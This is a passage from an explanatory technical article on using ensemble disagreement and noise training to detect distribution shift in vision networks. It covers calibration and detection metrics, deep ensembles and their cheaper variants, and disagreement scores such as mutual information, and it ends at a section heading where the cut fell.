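# Ensemble disagreement and noise training for detecting distribution shift in vision networks

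## What a shift detector must do and how it is scored

A vision network is a neural network that takes in an image and returns an answer about it, such as what kind of object it shows. It learns from a set of training images and is most reliable on new images of the same sort. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the network receives in use. Under shift, a network may assign a high probability to a wrong answer, which gives its users no reason to doubt it. Two families of methods aim to warn them. In ensemble disagreement, engineers train several networks for the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. In noise training, they train a network on artificially corrupted images or pure noise so that it handles such inputs better or gives uncertain answers to them.

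Driver-assistance systems show the practical need for shift detection. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), escalated an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). Tesla had already added software meant to detect degraded camera images. In the crashes under review, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. That July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how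 much time passes between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver getting an alert. The investigation was still open then, with no finding of a defect.

### Corrupted images and unknown objects

A much simpler system than Tesla's might be a network that sorts road users into cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, trained only on photographs taken on clear days. Using it behind a windscreen in fog would be an example of distribution shift.

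A corrupted input shows a known class in degraded form, such as a truck in fog, so a correct answer exists. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input shows something outside the network's list of classes, such as a moose when the list has no moose, so no answer on the list is correct. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between shifted images whose true label is one of the known classes and images from a different dataset whose label is none of them. Many papers use "OOD" for both, but the narrow sense is worth keeping because the two cases call for different behaviour. The network may well be right about a corrupted input, and its confidence should fall only as far as its accuracy does. For an OOD input, the only good output is a very uncertain one.

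### From an image to a probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a network outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 for car, truck and cyclist, the softmax probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts "car", and its maximum softmax probability is 0.84. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging an image as suspect when this maximum is low. The method needs no extra computation because the network already produces the probabilities. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat, and Gillis and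 Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat it as the standard reference point.

It is also unreliable, partly for reasons visible in the formula. Exponentials grow fast, so a small change in a logit changes the output a lot. Raising the first logit from 4 to 5 raises the top probability from 0.84 to 0.94. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so none can be assigned to "none of these". Only the differences between logits affect the result, so logits of −6, −8 and −9 give the same 0.84 as 4, 2 and 1, although all three are far lower. A network can therefore assign a high probability to a class even when the input is far from anything in its training data.

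Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out that a network's top probability can be a poor estimate of its chance of being correct and still rank images usefully. Suppose wrong answers tend to get a top probability of 0.90 and right answers 0.99. The 0.90 is far too high as a probability of being correct, but a threshold of 0.95 still separates the two groups well.

A low top probability can also have two different causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. An upright grey shape at dusk, twelve pixels tall, could be a pedestrian or a signpost, and a million more training images of the same quality would not settle which. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. A sharp, sunlit photograph of a motorised rickshaw is unambiguous, but a network that was never trained on rickshaws has no basis for an answer, and enough labelled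 examples would fix that. In both cases the softmax output might be an even split between two classes, so a single set of probabilities cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. If the car also had radar, the grey shape might no longer be ambiguous. Fog brings both kinds at once, because it removes detail and makes images unlike the training data if the network was trained on clear days.

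### Shifted, wrong, or how often wrong

People who build shift detectors often conflate three questions: whether an input is shifted, whether the network's answer is wrong, and what the error rate is on a batch of images. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the first two as related but separate problems. The third is about a group of images, and one can answer it without identifying any individual mistake.

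A foggy truck with a clear outline may get the right label, and a white van in full sun may come out as a truck. Invented numbers for 1,000 images show how much this matters:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Foggy images | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A perfect fog detector flags all 100 foggy images. It catches 30 of the 75 errors, but the other 70 images it flags are ones the network got right. A perfect error detector flags the 75 errors and leaves 70 of the foggy images unflagged. The answer to the batch question is an error rate of 7.5% for the whole set, or 30% for the foggy images, which may be all an engineer needs to decide whether to withdraw the network in bad weather.

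The first two questions have the same answer for OOD inputs, since any class the network assigns to a moose is wrong. The answers can differ for corrupted inputs, so a detector's success on the first question is weak evidence of success on the second.

### Scoring the probabilities

A network is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Calibration is relative to a particular population of images, so a network calibrated on clear days is not guaranteed to be calibrated in fog, and calibration tends to worsen under shift.

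Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the images:

ECE = Σ (share of images in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 60 of 100 images fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95, and the network classifies 51 of them correctly, an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.60, and it classifies 26 correctly, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The network is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the gaps don't cancel because the ECE uses their absolute values.

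ECE depends on the choice of bins, and, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, a useless model can get a perfect score. For example, if three classes are equally common, a network that assigns each class a probability of one third on every image is right a third of the time, so its ECE is zero.

A misleadingly good Brier score is harder to get. The score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the true class counts as 1 and every other class as 0. Ovadia and colleagues divide this by the number of classes. Some papers don't, so their figures on a ten-class problem are ten times larger. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first class correct, the squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and the score after division is 0.14 / 3, or about 0.05. If the second class was correct instead, the score is 1.14 / 3 = 0.38. Lower is better, and the network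 that always assigns one third to each class gets 0.22. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

ECE and the Brier score can be computed only when the correct label is one of the known classes. An OOD input such as the moose has no such label, so neither measure applies to it.

### Scoring the alarm

A detector is scored by how well its warning score separates two groups, which can be shifted and normal images or wrong and right answers. This separation is usually summarized by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of targets (shifted images or wrong answers) caught against the share of non-targets falsely flagged at every possible threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, with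 ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Here are made-up warning scores for 20 OOD images and 20 normal ones:

| Warning score | OOD images | Normal images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

There are 400 ways to pair an OOD image with a normal one, and AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the OOD image scores higher. The ten OOD images at 0.9 score higher than all 20 normal images, which gives 200 pairs. The nine at 0.5 score higher than the 16 normal images at 0.2, which gives another 144. The last OOD image doesn't score higher than any normal image, so AUROC is 344 / 400 = 0.86.

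In the fog example, a perfect fog detector has an AUROC of 1 for finding fog. By the same arithmetic, its yes-or-no output has an AUROC of only 0.66 for finding wrong answers in that set of 1,000. A reader who is given only the first score does not know the second.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a single strict threshold, where the true-positive rate is 95%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD images as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of normal images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images. In the table above, catching 19 of the 20 OOD images requires flagging every image that scores 0.5 or higher. Four of the 20 normal images score that high, so FPR95 is 4 / 20, or 20%.

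Other papers, such as *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization* (2021), treat normal images as the positive class. The threshold must then accept 95% of the normal images, and the false positives are OOD images accepted as normal. With the same 20 normal and 20 OOD images, accepting 19 normal ones means flagging only scores above 0.6. Ten OOD images are then accepted as normal, so FPR95 is 50%.

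The same detector produces both the 20% and the 50%. Papers' wording rarely makes clear which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) states its headline result as a false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, which by itself doesn't specify the positive class. Anyone comparing FPR95 across papers therefore has to check the definition first. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged. However, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted, AUROC doesn't account for how rare the targets are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when shifted images are rare.

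### The test images

To test on corrupted inputs, most researchers use two benchmarks from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C is built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles in images of 32 by 32 pixels. A program applies 15 types of corruption to each photograph, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as pixelation. Each type has five severities, which the paper describes as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", so each photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Every version keeps the original label, so accuracy, ECE and the Brier score can be computed at every severity. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, or 80 versions, which is one reason why averages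 from different papers may not match exactly.

The fog in these sets is synthetic. An algorithm generates a different random cloud pattern for each image and blends it in. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and this flat overlay does not reproduce that.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions, because a network trained on them will look more robust than it is. They supply four other corruption types for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter that imitates rain or mud on the lens, and they allow training with other distortions such as uniform noise. The rule matters for noise training because a network trained on Gaussian noise faces no real shift when tested on it.

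Researchers usually take OOD inputs from another dataset. For example, they may test a network trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers from SVHN, which all count as OOD because CIFAR-10's classes are all animals or vehicles. Gillis and Trappenberg list the common pairings, including CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the nature photographs of iNaturalist.

The difficulty depends largely on which dataset is paired with CIFAR-10. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in almost every respect, so a detector may succeed by picking up on colour or texture alone. CIFAR-100 is much closer. It shares no class with CIFAR-10, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that it has a class for pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has "automobile" and "truck". The benchmark counts a pickup as an unknown object, so a detector that accepts one as a truck is marked wrong, even though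 many people would call that label correct.

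## Why separately trained networks give different answers

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, task and training images but different random starting points. Engineers had long averaged the outputs of such networks to improve accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using them to estimate uncertainty as well, and researchers usually compare later methods with the one in that paper.

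### The deep-ensemble recipe

A network's output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random. A program then takes the training images in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. The recipe does this for M networks, with M = 5 as the suggested default:

1. Give each network its own random starting weights.
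2. Train each one on all the training images, shuffled into its own random order, with a proper scoring rule as the loss.
3. On a new image, run all M networks and average their probabilities.

Most classifiers already meet the condition on the loss, because they are usually trained with log loss, which, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The original recipe also included an optional step, training on images altered slightly to raise the loss, but it helped on only some datasets. The networks never interact, so engineers can train them all at once on separate machines.

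Averaging lowers the confidence of the answer when the members differ. Suppose three members trained on road users receive a picture of a moose (the numbers are invented):

| | Car | Truck | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Member B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Member C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Each member gives its top class a probability of at least 0.80, but no class averages more than 0.37 across the ensemble. If all three members had given "car" 0.90, the average would also be 0.90, and the ensemble would be as confident in the wrong answer as each member.

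Averaging also makes ordinary answers more accurate, because the members' mistakes partly cancel. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with Inception, a network design of the mid-2010s:

| Networks (M) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 6.1% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 5.3% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.6% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 0.789 |

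Top-1 error is how often the top predicted class is wrong. Adding a second network lowered this error by 1.7 percentage points. Going from five networks to ten doubled the computation but lowered it by only 0.4 points.

### Agreement near the data, divergence far from it

All members of the ensemble must learn to tell cars from trucks in thousands of clear-day photographs, so they mostly agree on new photographs of that kind. The loss is computed only on these training images, which include no moose. A member's output for a moose therefore depends on features it learned for other purposes. Those features depend partly on the member's random initialization, so members can give different answers.

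Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this with images from classes that were not in the training data. They trained ensembles on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested them on letters from NotMNIST. For each image they computed the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is low when one class dominates and high when the probabilities are spread evenly. As they added members, the entropy rose on letters but stayed low on digits. They saw the same pattern with networks trained on SVHN's house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Uncertainty estimates also improved with ensemble size when they tested networks trained only on ImageNet's dogs on its other pictures. They published these results as histograms, which show the direction of the effect but not how many unknown images a given threshold would detect.

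More recent measurements show disagreement growing with distance from the training data. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members output the same probabilities. It averaged 0.037 on ordinary test images, 0.176 on the most severely corrupted ones and 0.277 on SVHN.

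Ensemble members trained from different random starts can be equally accurate and still compute different functions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) examines why using the loss landscape, a surface whose height at each setting of the weights is the loss. Training moves downhill on this surface, which has many valleys of similar depth. Separate random starts led to solutions whose weights were almost unrelated and whose predictions differed. A straight line between two such solutions passes through a region of high loss. Curved paths of low loss also connect them, and along these paths the accuracy stays nearly constant while the predictions change.

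Staying close to one solution produced much less variety. On SVHN, the divergence among independently trained networks was 0.384, while sets of networks drawn from a single training run or its surroundings reached between 0.034 and 0.155. (Fort and colleagues used a different network from Zamyatin and colleagues, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.)

The picture of separate valleys may be too simple. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) notes that some researchers suspect independent solutions lie in the same valley once their neurons are reordered. Even if so, the networks' predictions still differ, because reordering neurons doesn't change what a network computes.

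### What to vary between members

In practice, a single random seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the images. Fort and colleagues varied the two separately and found that both add variety, but the starting weights add more. Image order mattered more at high learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. Even with the same starting weights and image order, two runs on graphics processors gave slightly different predictions, while runs on Google's TPU chips gave identical ones.

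The bootstrap, an older way to make ensemble members differ, trains each member on a different random sample of the data. Each sample consists of N random draws, with replacement, from the N training images. The chance that a given image is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 0.37 for large N. Each member therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct images, or roughly 31,600 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. The bootstrap suits learners that would otherwise all reach the same solution. Neural networks already differ because of their random starts, so they lose data and gain little. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their results worse.

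Cross-validation also gives members different data. In the five-fold version, engineers split the images into five parts and train five networks, each with a different part left out for testing. Many then keep all five networks as an ensemble. nnU-Net, widely used software for segmenting medical images (labelling every pixel, for example as organ or background), does this by default.

In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) checked 14 segmentation studies that estimated uncertainty with ensembles. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation, in which networks can disagree because they trained on different data. If most scans of a rare condition fall in one of the five parts of the data, the network trained without that part may differ from the other four on a new scan of the condition simply because it lacked examples that the others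 had. In a deep ensemble, every network trains on all the examples, so any disagreement reflects what the full training set does not determine.

Kirscher and colleagues trained deep ensembles and cross-validation ensembles, with five networks each, on MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina. Segmentation accuracy was nearly the same. The deep ensembles had lower calibration error on all three datasets, for example 0.167 against 0.193 on MRI. They were also slightly better at ranking which cases had gone wrong, though none of those differences was statistically significant. On two of the three datasets, the cross-validation ensembles' uncertainty more closely matched the places where human experts had drawn different outlines. On shifted data, neither kind was consistently better. Each deep-ensemble member trained on a quarter more images than its cross-validation counterpart, which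 may explain part of the difference in calibration.

### When members fail to differ

Ensemble members trained on the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes even when their seeds differ, so they are not independent. If two ten-class networks were each 90% accurate and their errors were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on 18% of images, and both would be wrong with different answers on about 1%, so they would disagree on about 19%. Fort and colleagues calculated this kind of upper limit for their networks and found that separately trained ones disagreed less than that.

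A misleading pattern in the data can cause this. If nearly all the trucks in a training set are on motorways, every member may learn to treat a motorway as evidence of a truck. Training from five random starts does not remove the pattern, so all five members could confidently classify a van on a motorway as a truck. Resemblance to a known class can have the same effect. In the NotMNIST test, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten 1.

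Shared pretraining is a more common cause today. Engineers usually download a large vision model already trained on a huge image collection, rather than train one from random weights. They replace its last layer and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own smaller dataset. If they build an ensemble by fine-tuning the same download five times, all five networks start with the same weights except in the new last layer.

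Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network stay in one valley, meaning that accuracy does not drop on a straight line between them. They compared ensembles of five such ResNet-50 networks with ensembles of five that had each been pretrained separately. Separate pretraining raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 62.2% to 64.7% on SUN-397, a set of scene photographs, but by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. Pushing the members further apart during fine-tuning helped up to a point, but once they left the valley they lost the benefit of pretraining and the ensemble got worse. These results measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about how well disagreement would reveal a shift.

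The new last layer still starts from random weights, and this alone can create useful variety between models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, a 2024 paper on fine-tuned image and language models, found that random last layers made models vary enough for their agreement to help predict their accuracy on shifted data. Changing the order of the data or training on subsets of it did not produce enough variety. This held even when only the last layer was trained.

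More variety has to come from the pretrained networks. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) describes building ensembles from networks that differ in their pretraining seed, pretraining data or size. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, use less computation by combining just two models, a large one and a much smaller one of another design. In one pair, the large model has 89 million weights and the small one has 9 million, which adds about a tenth to the computation. Averaging the two equally can give worse results than the large model alone, so they multiply each model's logits by a factor tuned on held-out images and add the results. The small model's factor can fall to zero if it doesn't help. The pair almost always separated right from wrong answers better than the large model alone. However, its warning score is one minus the top probability of the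 combined prediction, so it does not measure disagreement directly.

### Disagreement in larger networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement may also shrink because networks get bigger. The argument starts with an ensemble whose members are ensembles. Suppose the probability that a single network assigns to "car" for some image has a standard deviation of 0.30 across random starts. The standard deviation falls to 0.10 for the average of nine networks and to 0.03 for the average of 100. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between groups falls toward zero, even for an unfamiliar image such as a moose. The individual networks still differ as much as before, but averaging within each group hides those differences.

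Kirsch hypothesizes that a single large network already behaves like an ensemble. A wide layer adds up the contributions of many units, which may cancel much of the variation between trained networks. A related theoretical result is that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks trained on the same data converge to the same function, whatever their starting weights. Kirsch calls the connection speculative.

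Kirsch showed this effect with explicit groups by splitting 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on SVHN, and the AUROC for detecting SVHN slowly fell. Having fewer groups by itself makes disagreement harder to measure, but the uncertainty also shrank in a toy problem where the number of groups stayed at ten.

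The evidence on single networks is less clear-cut. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers with layers up to 128 times the base width and tested them on pictures of clothing. Average disagreement was higher on clothing than on digits by 0.188 for the narrowest networks and by 0.100 for the widest, yet the AUROC for detecting clothing rose from 0.824 to 0.848. AUROC depends only on how the images rank, so it need not fall when the scores shrink. An alarm threshold chosen for the narrow networks would still be wrong for the wide ones, because their scores are lower overall. The outcome may also depend on the data, since Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found detection got significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

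For large pretrained vision models, Kirsch tried to recover the hidden variation from inside a single network. Models such as ResNet-152 average information from different regions of an image before they answer. Kirsch removed that averaging and treated each region's output as a member of an ensemble, with up to 49 members in the ResNets. Disagreement among these members ranked the ResNets' right and wrong answers better than the original network's entropy did, but calibration got worse. After a standard correction to the probabilities, the ranking advantage remained only among images with low uncertainty. The result is weak support for the hypothesis because regions of a photograph also differ in what they show, and Kirsch says it is not proof. The direct evidence that width reduces disagreement between separately trained networks still comes from small, simple networks.

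Ensemble members can also learn similar functions without being large or pretrained. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks that process graphs, which are data made of nodes and links. Independently trained members learned very similar functions and still agreed under shift, even as their errors grew. The ensemble improved log loss by less than 3%.

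### Cheaper ensembles and what they lose

A deep ensemble of five costs five times as much as one network to train, store and run. Several methods try to get similar variety for less:

| Method | Source of the members | Weights stored | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M training runs | M networks | M full passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random units switched off in one network | 1 network | 1 full pass per sample |
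| Snapshot ensemble | M saved stages of one training run | M networks | M full passes |
| BatchEnsemble | One set of weights, rescaled for each member | 1 network plus small vectors | M passes, run as one batch |
| Shared-trunk ensemble | M branches on shared early layers | 1 trunk plus M branches | 1 trunk pass plus M branches |
| Last-layer ensemble | M final layers on one network | 1 network plus M small layers | 1 full pass plus M small layers |

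Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on after training, so repeated passes over one image give different outputs. This needs only one training run, but Fort and colleagues found that the resulting networks stay close to a single solution, and Gillis and Trappenberg add that the networks' outputs are highly correlated. Snapshot ensembles have a similar weakness because all their members come from one run.

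*BatchEnsemble* (2020) introduced a method in which all members share one weight matrix, and each member multiplies it entry by entry with its own matrix built from two vectors. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, five separate networks need about 1.31 million weights, while a five-member BatchEnsemble needs about 267,000, which is 2% more than a single network.

Zamyatin and colleagues tested what that saving costs. The table gives disagreement and AUROC on SVHN, and ECE on the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

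| Method | Disagreement | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.893 | 0.323 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.010 | 0.888 | 0.308 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.122 | 0.884 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.277 | 0.924 | 0.206 |

BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network. In a separate test on digits, its members had almost identical weights and almost never disagreed. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the better results originally reported for BatchEnsemble largely to bigger networks and longer training. Monte Carlo dropout improved calibration but not detection.

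Last-layer ensembles need the least compute to run, because the image passes through the main network only once. They are the extreme case of a shared trunk, where branches that split off later need less compute but can also differ less. When the main network is frozen, the training loss for a plain final layer has only one minimum, so different random starts lead towards the same solution. Stopping training early may preserve some of the initial differences, which would fit the 2024 work on fine-tuned models, where random last layers gave useful variety.

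Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, tried to force the members apart. One option is to penalise similar weights, but the members' predictions can remain nearly identical even when their weights are very different. Their own method gives each member a small intermediate layer and penalises correlations between the activations of those layers, that is, between the values they compute for the same images. They trained a small network on five of CIFAR-10's classes and used the other five as OOD inputs, with ten members in each ensemble:

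| Method | Variance of predictions (× 1,000) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 |
| Last layers, weight penalty | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 |
| Last layers, covariance penalty | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 |

The covariance penalty restored much of the missing variety and improved calibration, but detection got worse. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues conclude that extra variety helps detection only when the main network's features are good enough. On a stronger ResNet-18, the covariance method beat the weight penalty, with an AUROC of 0.858 against 0.843 on OOD images similar to the training data and 0.912 against 0.892 on very different ones. Too strong a penalty reduced these scores to 0.765 and 0.833. The maximum softmax probability of the same ResNet-18, without an ensemble, scored 0.859 and 0.909.

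## Turning several outputs into one disagreement score

An ensemble of five networks returns five sets of class probabilities for every image. To rank images or set an alarm threshold, engineers have to reduce these to one number. Four scores are common, and they can rank the same images differently, because some rise when every member spreads its probability across several classes, while others rise only when the members' probabilities differ.

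### Four common scores

In the formulas below, pₘ(k) is the probability that member m gives to class k, and p̄(k) is its average over the M members.

For one image, vote disagreement is the share of pairs of ensemble members whose top classes differ. Five members form ten pairs, and a three-to-two split makes six of those pairs differ, so the score is 6/10 = 0.6.

The summed variance uses the probabilities themselves. It is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, added up over the classes:

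V = Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ [pₘ(k) − p̄(k)]²

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄(k) ln p̄(k)

With two classes and natural logarithms, it ranges from zero to ln 2, or 0.693.

Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual members:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The term "mutual information" comes from information theory. Suppose we pick an ensemble member at random and then draw a label according to its probabilities. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing which member we picked reduces uncertainty about the label. If all members output the same probabilities, knowing the member doesn't help, and the score is zero.

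### Five members, four images

Suppose five members classify vehicles as trucks or cars. In the table, the first number of each pair is the probability of "truck", and ties count as votes for "truck".

| Image | Members' outputs | Vote disagreement | Summed variance | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 0.5/0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
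| B | Three 0.99/0.01, two 0.01/0.99 | 0.6 | 0.461 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |
| C | All 0.99/0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| D | Three 0.51/0.49, two 0.49/0.51 | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |

Image A could be a distant vehicle in poor light. Every member gives each class equal probability, so predictive entropy is at its maximum, but mutual information is zero because the members' predictions are identical. Image B could be a motorised rickshaw. Each member gives one class almost all the probability, but that class differs between members. Predictive entropy is nearly as high as for A, and mutual information is also high.

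On image D the votes split three to two, as on B, but every member is close to undecided. Vote disagreement is the same for both images because it ignores how confident each member is. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trace this to replacing a member's probabilities with its top class. This sets the member's own entropy to zero, so doubt within the members can show up as disagreement between them. They conclude that vote disagreement reflects total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part.

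Image C could be a clear photograph of a truck, or a photograph of a car that all five members classify as a truck because it is on a motorway. If both photographs produce the same five outputs, any score computed from those outputs is the same for both, so no formula or threshold can accept the correct answer and flag the wrong one. Catching the error requires other information, such as the networks' internal features, a second sensor or the correct label.

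### Deriving the entropy split

The definition of mutual information already implies that predictive entropy is the sum of two parts. To see why the second part measures disagreement, one needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ p(k) ln[p(k) / q(k)]

It is zero when the two sets match and positive otherwise. Applying it to member m and the ensemble average, and writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference, gives

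KL(pₘ‖p̄) = −H(pₘ) − Σₖ pₘ(k) ln p̄(k)

The next step is to average both sides over the members. The first term on the right becomes minus the average member entropy. In the second term only pₘ(k) varies between members, and its average is p̄(k), so the term becomes −Σₖ p̄(k) ln p̄(k), which is the predictive entropy. Therefore

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = MI

Mutual information is thus the members' average divergence from the ensemble's prediction, and

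predictive entropy = average member entropy + mutual information

For image B, this is 0.674 = 0.056 + 0.618.

The derivation requires p̄ to be the plain average of the probabilities. Some engineers average the logits instead, which, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, changes the ensemble's confidence. It also makes the split invalid. For example, if two members output 0.99/0.01 and 0.5/0.5, averaging their logits gives a prediction with an entropy of 0.31. The members' average entropy is 0.37, so the difference is negative and cannot measure disagreement.

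In the 2017 conference version of their deep-ensembles paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of the members' KL divergences from the average. Their score is therefore M times the mutual information. On image B, the three members that favour "truck" contribute 0.462 each and the other two contribute 0.851 each. The total is 3.09, five times the mutual information of 0.618. The factor of M does not change how a given ensemble ranks images, but a threshold chosen for the sum with five members would be wrong for ten.

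The summed variance is closely related to mutual information. Entropy is the average of −ln p, which measures how surprising an outcome of probability p is. Kirsch and Gal replace −ln p with 1 − p, its straight-line approximation near p = 1. Entropy then becomes 1 − Σₖ p(k)², and mutual information becomes exactly the summed variance. For image B, the simplified entropies are 0.481 for the average and 0.020 for each member, and the difference is 0.461, as in the table. The approximation is poor for small probabilities, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches 0 while 1 − p never exceeds 1. Mutual information is therefore more sensitive than the summed variance to differences between small probabilities, such as 0.001 and 0.02.

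Other scores compare the members with each other instead of with their average. One that Gillis and Trappenberg review is the average KL divergence over all pairs of members. It has no upper limit, so a single probability near zero can dominate it. If the members' confidence on image B rose from 0.99 to 0.999, this score would rise from 2.16 to 3.31, but mutual information only from 0.618 to 0.665. A version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded and symmetric, but less sensitive. For both, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the ensemble size.

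### Disagreement about a distance

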